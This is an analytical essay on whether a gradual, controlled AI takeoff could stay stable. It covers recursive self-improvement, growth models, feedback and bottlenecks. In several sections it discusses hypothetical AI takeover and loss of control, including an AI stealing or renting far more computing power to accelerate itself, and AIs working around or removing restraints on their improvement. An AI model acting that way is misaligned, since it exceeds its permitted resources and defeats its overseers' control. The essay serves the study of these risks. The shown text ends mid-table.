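# Could a soft Singularity stay stable? The instability objection to a controlled AI takeoff

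## What a soft Singularity is, and what it would mean for it to be stable

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds more capable than human ones, and those minds take over driving progress. Artificial intelligence is the usual candidate, though writers have also considered enhanced human brains and computer networks. In a *soft Singularity*, the change takes years or longer, and people live through it well. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed a hope of this kind in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. The instability objection is that a soft Singularity would not stay soft, because once AI systems improve AI systems, small deviations would grow and take the process outside the range anyone had planned for.

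By late 2026 the question had become practical. The blogger McDonald, in *The scary, scary singularity*, quotes Altman as telling a podcast in mid-2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity". If that is even roughly right, people are already deciding how much AI research to hand over to AI systems and which checks to keep, while measurements of the resulting acceleration are still coming in.

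### Good's argument and its proviso

The underlying argument comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process that drives it is now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems contribute to the design of better AI systems, which contribute more in turn.

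Good had a predecessor in the mathematician John von Neumann. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann described a critical size for machines that build other machines. This size bears on stability because the process is "degenerative" below it but can become explosive above it, with each machine producing others more complex than itself.

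Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one before or how long each round of design takes. If every gain is half the size of the last, the total gain is finite (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), so capability levels off. Good used the word more loosely than the mathematics might suggest. In his earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he said that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science.

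Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this passage tend to leave out the condition. Barrat reads the condition strictly, to mean that the machine itself would have to tell people how to control it, because Good did not assume they would know.

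Good's docility condition covers only the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, Good added, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The argument gives no reason to expect the tenth machine to be as docile as the first. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. But giving a machine that aim does not ensure that it will survive many rounds of redesign.

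Good became pessimistic late in life for a different reason. His 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

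### Vinge's three outcomes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did more than anyone to attach the word "Singularity" to this idea. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *Singularity*, a message to an email list of futurists, Vinge (1998) sorted the possibilities into no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. *Takeoff* here means the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman intelligence.

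According to Vinge (2005), a soft takeoff takes years, and people might never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and arrives without obvious precursors. For the case where no Singularity happens, Vinge half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware it runs on. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement would bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. Progress would continue at increasing expense without ever running away.

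In his 2005 talk, Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but thought it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one. The onset of a hard takeoff would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, with the sort of warning an avalanche gives, and it might well be impossible to plan for rationally. A slow change at least leaves people time to plan and to correct mistakes. Vinge also hoped to gain that time by amplifying human intelligence alongside AI.

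Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff but thought other outcomes more likely. In replies to critics in 1998, he called a slow transition "ever so much safer" and added, "I hope for one". Yet in the message to the email list, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely and no Singularity second, with the gentle route behind both. His view had not changed ten years later. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes an essay in which he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. To support this possibility, he compared it to fast-spreading malicious software and to the rise of humans among slower-changing animals. Neither comparison is very close, because a computer worm copies itself quickly but does not get any better at it, and the rise of humans was quick only by the standards of evolution.

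### Soft, benign and controlled

Here, a takeoff is *soft* if it is slow, *benign* if people come through it well, and *controlled* if people or institutions deliberately set its pace and direction. Discussions of takeoff tend to conflate the three. For instance, the community site LessWrong defines a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, then says that maintaining control of the ascent should make it easier for a friendly AI to emerge. This seems to assume that a slow takeoff would be controlled and that control would lead to a good result.

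A soft takeoff need not be benign. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances, but he warns that a rogue AI in control of the Earth would not necessarily respect human values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress packed into a few years, which is long enough to count as soft. The dangers the paper lists include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. The ruler of such an autocracy could control every stage of the transition without benefiting the subjects.

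A change can also be soft, and perhaps benign, with nobody in charge. The gentle route in Vinge's list takes its name from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* and belongs to a family of scenarios in which the internet becomes intelligent. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had happened centuries ago. In the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan made nearly the same point about markets and companies, which developed without an overall plan and routinely produce things, such as a Boeing 747, that no one person fully understands.

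In theory, a takeoff can be both fast and controlled. In the 1962 essay, Good pictured medicine making "giant strides every month" and wanted there eventually to be only one of the great machines, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, contrasted a controlled intelligence explosion, which would also be fast but would benefit humanity enormously, with an uncontrolled one that could destroy everything people value. Good's 1959 hope hardly needed human control at all, since machines that truly aimed to serve people could be left to do so on their own.

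A soft Singularity is by definition gradual and benign, so it can fail either by speeding up or by becoming harmful at the same speed. It may or may not be controlled. Control matters to the argument as one possible way to prevent either failure.

### What "stable" means

A system is stable if small disturbances to it shrink, and unstable if they grow. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back when nudged, whereas a ball balanced on a hilltop rolls away, faster as it goes. *Damping* is the general word for whatever makes a disturbance shrink.

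The same idea applies to a process that goes in rounds, as AI design does. If each round multiplies a deviation from the intended course by a factor g, a deviation of size d becomes d × gⁿ after n rounds. With g = 0.8, a deviation of 1% falls to about 0.1% after ten rounds. With g = 1.2, it rises to about 6% after ten and 38% after twenty. After one round the deviations are 0.8% and 1.2%, and an observer with imperfect instruments could easily fail to tell them apart.

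AI ability rises throughout any takeoff, so a takeoff is stable if it returns to its course, or to the range around it, after a disturbance. For example, if ability normally doubles every year, and a breakthrough cuts the doubling time to nine months for a while before it returns to a year, the pace is stable even though ability is growing exponentially. A stable takeoff isn't necessarily a good one, since a dictatorship that recovers from every revolt is also stable. Some unstable positions can also be held with effort, as when a person keeps a broom upright on an open palm by moving the hand faster than the broom falls.

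Three things in a soft Singularity might behave like either ball: the pace of growth, the goals of the AI systems, and the balance of power among people, firms, states and AIs. A research advance may speed up the next one, and rising difficulty may or may not then bring the pace back down. An AI system may pursue something slightly different from what its makers intended, and then help to design its successor. The successor may correct the error, or it may inherit the error and add its own, which is called *goal drift*. A small lead in power may shrink as rivals catch up, or it may help the leader gain a larger one.

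Any of these could hold while another failed. Ability might double every year, for example, while the systems' goals slipped a little with each generation. They can also destabilise one another. Vinge argued in 1993 that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestrained one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The goals of the machines in use would then get worse even if no designer made a mistake.

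### The objection, premise by premise

No single author has set out the whole objection, but its versions combine into one argument. AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI systems. Each improvement then leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the rising difficulty of the research, so the loop is *self-amplifying*. Small deviations in pace, goals or the balance of power therefore grow from round to round. Human correction comes too late or is too weak to shrink them, and anyone who slows down to apply it falls behind competitors. The process eventually moves outside the range anyone planned for, where there is no particular reason to expect it to stay slow or to go well for people. So a soft Singularity, even if one began, would not last.

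The replies mostly grant the first link, but those who think the change will stay gradual by itself deny that improvement outweighs rising difficulty. In the 1998 debate Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the Singularity, argued that positive feedback vastly speeds things up and tends to push them to "unreasonable" extremes. Sullivan answered that engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next, and saw no reason why the following step should be explosive rather than exponential. More recently, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has given the doubters some mathematical support by showing that growth toward a vertical asymptote, where ability would become infinite at a finite date, requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero. This counts against the most extreme curve, but growth well short of it could still be too fast for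 a legislature.

One can also accept the amplification but deny that it makes every deviation grow. On this view, the outcome depends on how strongly the feedback loop responds, how long a change's effect takes to return (the *feedback delay*), and where corrections enter. The broom on the palm is a small example.

A narrower reply concerns only goals. Its defenders focus on a system's *decision architecture*, which covers how its goals, choices and permission to change itself fit together, and who can overrule it. They argue that with the right architecture, a system would pass its goals on intact, or would be *corrigible*, meaning it would accept and help with correction by the people responsible for it. Errors in goals would then shrink from one generation to the next, even if the loop accelerated out of control.

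Supporters of international agreements or an outright halt reject the claim that competition rules out slowing down. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI is approaching a critical threshold and that crossing it "is not inevitable". Vinge, by contrast, thought in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because whoever forbade an advance would ensure that someone else got it first.

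One can also accept that the process would outrun everyone's plans and still deny that it would be unstable. Vinge described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is a claim about forecasting. An unpredictable process can still stay within bounds, as a marble rattling around a bowl does even though nobody can say exactly where it will be in ten seconds.

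## The argument that self-improvement must either stall or explode

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the human world "transient and noncoherent; meta-unstable, precariously balanced", though it is natural to think of it as stable and of AI as the disturbance. He expected change in two stages. In the first and slower stage, which he called Horizon, the first minds more capable than human ones would complicate history while technology and intelligence sped each other up. This could last a generation. In the second, somebody would write an AI that could improve its own software, and the rest might take a fraction of a second.

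A soft Singularity would need a very long Horizon. Yudkowsky thought that one species in a thousand might be built for that, but that humans, as socially competitive individuals, were not. He also thought that no deliberate effort would change this, and that trying would only make extinction more likely. He offered these claims as informed guesses, without deriving them. He had little reason to look for ways to prolong the slow stage, because he wanted it to end quickly (his T-shirts gave 2005 as the target date). By 2008 he had come to see an AI with the wrong goals as a mortal danger. He still thought that the slow stage could not last, but he now had an argument for that view.

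### Feeding a process back into itself

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post from his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what changes when an AI works on its own design. In his example, programmers give an AI the ordinary task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. The AI's own memory uses the old method, so it can install the new one in itself and start the next task with a better mind. Humans developed science with brains that evolution produced, but they have never been able to use science to redesign those brains.

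Yudkowsky read the historical record as two long experiments in which the source of improvement stayed much the same. In the first, selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so evolution seems not to have had sharply diminishing returns. In the second, brains changed little while people accumulated knowledge and technology, and output grew exponentially or a little faster. In recursive self-improvement, the source of improvement would not stay constant, because each improvement to an AI could make it better at improving itself.

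He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received rises in a straight line, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, output feeds back into input, and the total grows exponentially through compound interest. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my. An AI that redesigns itself would connect a whole chain of such processes, from finished products through knowledge and research methods down to the algorithms it thinks with.

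Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to flatline or to blow up. Two kinds of real program had flatlined. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself once for a gain of perhaps 50%, but doing so again gains nothing more. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO revised its own rules of thumb, and some of the revisions led to a few more before the improvement stopped. For improvement to continue at a pace people could live with, Yudkowsky thought, it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

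The next day's post, *Hard Takeoff*, added a way for a slow process to speed up without any new idea. An AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, which was Yudkowsky's example of a poor return, the changes now take five years. Every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware base and so tends to produce more improvements. The added computing power comes from outside the self-improvement loop, and nothing in the scenario slows the process down again.

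Yudkowsky did admit a possible loophole, that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. He thought this contrived, but it is plausible because a designer who can see which improvements are easy will make those first, whereas evolution takes whatever turns up. The other half of the historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of brains grew even if the brains themselves may have stayed the same. Yudkowsky noted that this growth might have helped. Progress can be exponential even as ideas become steadily harder to find, if the number of researchers also grows exponentially.

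### How narrow the keyhole is

Yudkowsky warned that solving equations like the one for the bond would not describe a real self-improving AI. They can still show how much precision the argument needs. The usual choice is

dy/dt = y^k

where y is ability, measured so that y = 1 at the start, and k sets how strongly the rate of improvement responds to ability. If k = 1, doubling ability doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. If k is smaller, doubling ability less than doubles the rate, and if k is larger, it more than doubles it. For any k other than 1, the solution is

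y = [1 + (1 − k)t]^(1/(1 − k))

With k = 0.9 this is (1 + 0.1t)^10. With k = 1.1 it is 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10, which becomes infinite at t = 10.

| | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at t = 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Ability at t = 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| Ability at t = 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |
| Time for the first 1,024-fold gain | 10 | 6.9 | 5 |
| Time for the second | 20 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
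| Time for the third | 40 | 6.9 | 1.25 |

At t = 1 the highest curve is only about a tenth above the lowest, but by t = 5 it is eighteen times as high. This is because, as the bottom rows show, each thousandfold gain takes twice as long as the one before when k = 0.9 and half as long when k = 1.1. The pace is steady only when k = 1, which economists call a knife-edge case, so within this formula Yudkowsky is right that steady growth needs an exact value.

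But the formula never produces a stall. With k = 0.9, ability keeps rising forever, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling, and with k = 0 it rises in a straight line. The possible curves range continuously from near-stagnation to rapid divergence. A process that stops improving altogether, as EURISKO did, has run out of opportunities, and modeling that requires a ceiling, which the formula leaves out.

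The table also doesn't specify a unit of time. If the unit is a year, all three curves take between five and ten years to reach the first thousandfold gain, and all three count as soft takeoffs up to that point. If the unit is a week, all three pass that mark within ten weeks, including the one that slows down throughout. The value of k determines whether the pace rises or falls as ability grows, but whether people can keep up depends at least as much on how fast the process starts and how far it has to go.

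In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the knife-edge depends largely on modelling the rate of improvement as a power of y. If the rate is y × log(y) instead, y outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. This case breaks the formula's neat division, but growth this fast doesn't support the case for a gentle takeoff.

Ord also describes an economic model of AI research that shows where k might come from. In the model, AI systems do the research and the available computing power stays fixed, so more efficient software means more researchers. The model gives k = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, a β of 0.6 makes k equal to 1.1, while a β of 0.8 makes it 0.9. So k can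 be near the border without any strange coincidence, and a modest error in estimating λ or β can then put the forecast on the wrong side.

### Objections and replies

In the comments, Phil Goetz, who had worked on AI software for the American military research agency DARPA, called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim. He found the intuition convincing only if the process had no *negative feedback* anywhere, which seemed unlikely. Negative feedback is damping that a process triggers in itself, as when a warm room makes a thermostat turn off the heating.

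Yudkowsky asked for an example of a mechanism that could keep self-improvement stable, other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. His own example from the human economy was that governments and bureaucracies add obstacles whenever times are good enough that nobody objects. But he blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which he did not expect an AI to share. He also asked why an AI wouldn't simply remove such a mechanism if one existed.

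This answer is fair for paperwork but much less convincing for obstacles that are part of the work itself, because a clever AI may need fewer experiments but can't eliminate the time each one takes to run. Goetz gave diminishing returns as an example, arguing that research within a single field brings roughly logarithmic returns, so steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Knowledge as a whole has kept building on itself by spreading into new fields, but an AI that studies only how to improve itself stays in one field.

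Goetz also doubted that stupidity would go away. Societies and organisations grow until they are about as complicated as their members can manage, so smarter members end up with harder problems. The same could happen to a large population of AIs, whose incentives might also conflict. In his reply, Yudkowsky pictures a single agent that wants to improve as fast as possible. An AI whose goals included limiting how fast it improves would have no reason to remove that limit, although building such an AI is a separate problem.

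For Goetz's purpose, negative feedback that limits speed is more useful than negative feedback that limits ability. A ceiling on ability, such as a physical limit on computing, eventually makes growth level off, but if the plateau is far above human level, this happens too late to make the climb gentle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a minimum time for each cycle of self-improvement. If each cycle adds a fixed proportion to ability and the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, even if the growth rate was rising before, without anyone having to choose an exact value of k.

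The speed of this exponential growth depends on the minimum time each trip around the loop takes. Suppose each trip adds 10%. If a trip takes at least a month, ability can roughly triple in a year. If it can take as little as a day, the same 10% compounds to a factor of about 10^15. The loops in AI research vary even more widely. Ord lists the design of a new generation of chip-printing machines, which takes decades, better initial training of a model, which takes months, and changes to the software around a model, which can take seconds. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves. So there is probably a minimum, but that alone doesn't make the process slow.

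A later commenter objected that Yudkowsky had set up a false dichotomy. In dy/dt = my, the growth rate m can take any value, so there is no special keyhole value and no line between fast and slow. The sensible thing would be to estimate m. This is right about pace, since the equation is as happy with a doubling time of a century as with one of a day. However, it fixes the exponent at exactly 1, and Yudkowsky's doubt was about whether the exponent would stay there. With k = 1.1 a smaller m only postpones the divergence, from ten years if m is 1 per year to a hundred if it is 0.1. (Though a hundred years would be a very useful delay.)

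In the same discussion Yudkowsky restated his claim in terms of human timescales, saying that an AI would be either so slow that it is stuck or too fast for anyone to follow. He did not think this a radical prediction. Most of the universe is too hot or too cold for people, and he argued that an AI's speed probably won't suit them either if there is no reason for it to. Goetz answered that there is a reason for the speed to start in the human range, whatever happens later. People do all the work of improving the AI at first, possibly for many years, and even afterwards it relies on the human economy to build its parts.

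Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this. He wrote in the first post that an early AI would stall if left to itself, and that its programmers would have to push it along until its own improvements were large enough to cascade. He and Goetz disagreed about how the AI would take over that work from its programmers. Yudkowsky expected the runaway to begin around when an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Goetz thought that if it began that late, people might have years or decades of warning, and that if they added abilities one at a time, the AI would improve more gradually. Goetz was arguing only about the first year or decade, and he seems to have the better case for that period. His argument leaves open what happens once people are no longer doing most of the work.

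Yudkowsky later applied the idea to the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, in a passage quoted by the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had been exactly as strong as Lee by then. AlphaGo won four games out of five. This is decent evidence that an AI can pass through the range of the best human players quickly. But DeepMind's engineers, not AlphaGo, were improving its design, so the match isn't evidence either way on whether a closed loop must explode.

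Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive as well. He argued that many things in an economy speed one another up, and the total usually still grows exponentially. He agreed that a feedback loop could run away if it was much stronger than everything holding it back, so the question is how strong the loop is.

### From a keyhole to a rate of return

The central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much an AI gains by spending its mental effort on getting more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which give it more mental effort to spend. Yudkowsky called this yield *returns on cognitive reinvestment* and treated its size as an open problem. He left the question of whether an AI's goals are good for separate treatment.

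He introduced the problem with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. Fermi had the team pull out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps until that average was 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and they shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

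About 0.6% of the neutrons in such a pile come out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, the multiplication factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have faded. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the factor to 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, much too fast for anyone to respond with a control rod. A tiny difference in the makeup of the feedback loop therefore separated a controllable reaction from a disaster. Fermi knew this beforehand and had calculated when the pile would reach the threshold.

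Yudkowsky drew the lesson that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium. He added that uranium doesn't push the rod back out, whereas an AI may work around whatever is in its way. These are good reasons for caution, and he did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. Still, the example counts against the keyhole argument and against his 1998 view that no deliberate effort could prolong a slow stage. Fermi's team got through a very narrow gap because they knew where it was and could adjust as they went, so a soft takeoff is very unlikely only if nobody is controlling it.

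Yudkowsky now distinguished three cases, including a soft takeoff. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns fall so steeply that a million artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one, and it is cheaper to employ people. In an "intelligence combustion", the soft takeoff, returns are just high enough to sustain growth. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work until output doubles in between a month and a year, which gives people some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself by rewriting software or acquiring servers, without waiting for new chip factories. He still favoured the explosion hypothesis, but he described the cases as points along a spectrum.

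The historical evidence in the paper is mixed, and Yudkowsky concluded that it showed no single law of returns. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. Better algorithms can do much more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with about a fifth of the computing speed. The number of scientific papers doubles roughly every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky suspected that many fields make about the same progress each year as before. He blamed this on social factors that dilute the average contribution. Even so, it is a large example of diminishing returns in research, the activity that an AI would take over.

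Yudkowsky's best argument concerns computer chips. If human researchers double chip speed every 18 months, and AI researchers running on those chips then take over, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In the equation above this is k = 2, because the chips' rate of improvement and the researchers' working speed are both proportional to chip speed. Yudkowsky did not believe the figure. He argued that anyone who expects rising difficulty to cancel the acceleration must explain why it did not stop human engineers. Without such an explanation, they would have to assume that chips become much harder to improve just as AIs take over the job.

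That challenge has at least a partial answer. The engineers kept up because Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation, so difficulty may have been rising steeply all along. The important comparison is between the growth of computing power and the growth of investment, and Yudkowsky noted that computing power had doubled in less time. This points to an exponent above 1 if faster AI researchers could replace all of the investment. They could not do so quickly, because part of the money went into factories, and faster thinking does not speed up physical steps in construction such as the setting of concrete.

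### What survives of the argument

A soft takeoff does not need exact tuning. Several years of rapid but manageable growth are compatible with a range of exponents, and a minimum time for each improvement loop can turn accelerating growth into exponential growth. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also sets aside the restraints that a controlled takeoff would rely on, such as monitoring that slows AI down or an AI that prefers not to improve at full speed. This was sensible, because nobody needs to prevent an explosion that cannot happen. But an estimate of how fast an unrestrained AI could improve is not evidence that restraint would fail.

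He was right that past growth is a poor guide once AI does the research, because the new loop contains a connection that the old one lacked. A soft start is also weak evidence that the takeoff will stay soft. With k = 1.1 and a unit of one year, the curve after one year is still close to one that will keep slowing down, yet the first thousandfold gain takes five years and the third takes fifteen months. Ord reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that formula. Returns measured over a limited range can be evidence for or against an explosion, but they cannot establish whether one will happen, and measurements of AI ability are rough.

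Even steady exponential growth, the narrow case between stalling and exploding, could be too fast. Ord gives the example of AI research that follows the same course as before but ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress.

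## The case that the change stays gradual by itself

A takeoff could stay slow without anyone holding it back if the world is hard to change quickly. Several of the people who commented on Vinge's idea alongside Yudkowsky in 1998 took some version of this view. They accepted that machines would probably become more capable than people, but expected experiments, money, other people and the growing difficulty of the work to limit the pace.

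### Drag, difficulty and other people

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such a term always exists. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Power fails, equipment breaks, and a small group that raced ahead would still need supplies and protection from an "outraged humanity". He thought most people would barely notice that the group had gone.

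A resistive term in an equation is subtracted from the rate of growth. For example, if ability y starts at 1 and grows as dy/dt = y², it becomes infinite at t = 1. Subtracting a resistance of 0.5y only delays the infinity to about t = 1.39, because y² soon becomes much larger than 0.5y. Subtracting 0.001y³ instead removes the infinity, and ability levels off at 1,000. But ability still reaches 500 at about t = 1.005, compared with t = 0.998 without resistance. So Benford was right that a resistive term can remove the infinity if it rises steeply enough with ability, but growth may be almost as fast before it levels off.

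Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect resistance to rise. If an engineer working to make itself smarter makes the easiest improvements first, the task gets harder. People who foresee a runaway, he argued, assume that each 1% gain stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century but didn't accelerate. Computers made chip engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Hanson wrote that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

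Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from a rise in its growth rate. Faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which makes the economy larger once but needn't make it grow faster every year afterwards. This is right about a single improvement, but in recursive self-improvement each jump makes the next one come sooner, and few of Hanson's examples work like that. AI software that needs half the computing power lets its owner run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, while teaching a student well doesn't produce a second student. The chip industry comes closest to such a loop, and it kept up its pace only by spending more and more on research.

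The philosopher Max More was prepared to grant human-level AI, and even that it would be easy to speed up, but he doubted that speed alone would achieve much. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies and people, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

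In 1998, More attached conditions to this forecast that look weaker now. He thought a handful of superfast minds would make little difference, but millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". Astral Codex Ten's summary of Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model quotes an estimate that a tenth of the computing power needed to train a human-level AI could afterwards run 100 million copies of it. More also expected physical change to take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence.

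Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, was more interested in whether everyone would surge together. Technology spreads through trade, publication and imitation, but those who have it can also use it to develop more. If they develop it faster than it spreads, the gap between groups widens. Suppose followers stay one year behind a leader. If ability doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable. If it doubles every three months, the same one-year lag makes the leader sixteen times as capable. Technology therefore has to spread faster as growth speeds up to keep the gap in capability constant.

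Sandberg thought it often does spread faster. The mobile phone, which Swedes in the 1980s called the "yuppie's teddy bear", had become an ordinary possession by the time he wrote. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field, because advanced projects need many kinds of specialist and hiring them makes the group larger. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. AI weakens this restraint, since a company running millions of capable AI systems has specialists in every field. Sandberg concluded only that neither the levelling forces nor the dividing ones are always stronger.

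### Weak links

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since developed More's point into a model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat the production of goods and ideas as chains of tasks, in which the slowest tasks, or weak links, hold back the whole. In American data, they find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But as machines take over more tasks, output increasingly depends on the tasks that people still do. Software, in Jones's example, makes up about 2% of the economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make people only about 2% richer.

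The resulting forecasts are very modest by AI researchers' standards. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper's figures suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, mostly because its author expects automation sooner.

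How much a weak link matters depends on whether more of the fast tasks can make up for less of the slow ones. Suppose AI makes 90% of research instantaneous and leaves 10% to people. If the steps have to follow one another, research becomes at most ten times faster. The standard economic formula represents substitution with a parameter, ρ, and the maximum speed-up is 0.1^(1/ρ). Steps in strict sequence correspond to ρ = −1. Davidson chose −0.5, which allows somewhat more substitution and raises the maximum to a hundredfold. Both limits are finite, so weak links rule out an infinite rate, but a hundredfold speed-up would still fit a century of research into a year.

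*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking is the last bottleneck, and that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that still needs human oversight prevents a singularity. But even if each step has to wait for the one before it, a 1% human share allows up to a hundredfold speed-up.

People may not keep their share, either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar model to AI research and finds that growth slows if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a competing model, in which different kinds of innovation form a connected network and a runaway remains possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI learns to do the remaining human tasks. This makes weak links an unreliable way to keep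 the change gradual, because the AI progress they are supposed to slow also removes them.

### What an infinite rate would require

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives better mathematical support for the idea that the most extreme growth is unlikely. Ord starts from the fact that AI improves in rounds, with each model helping to build its successor. The successor's extra ability doesn't contribute to the next round until the successor is running. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, which is the feedback delay of the whole loop. The howl from a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

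A curve with a vertical asymptote gets steeper without limit before some fixed date. Steepness is the gain in each round divided by the time the round takes, but large gains alone cannot produce such a curve. If every round takes at least a week, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any date, and a limited number of finite gains has a finite total. Reaching infinity by a given date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date, which is possible only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that their lengths add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The gains must also add up to more than any finite number, but each gain can be small.

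The table compares two processes that start with an ability of 10.

| Time | Each round takes 6 months and squares ability | Each round takes half as long as the last and adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
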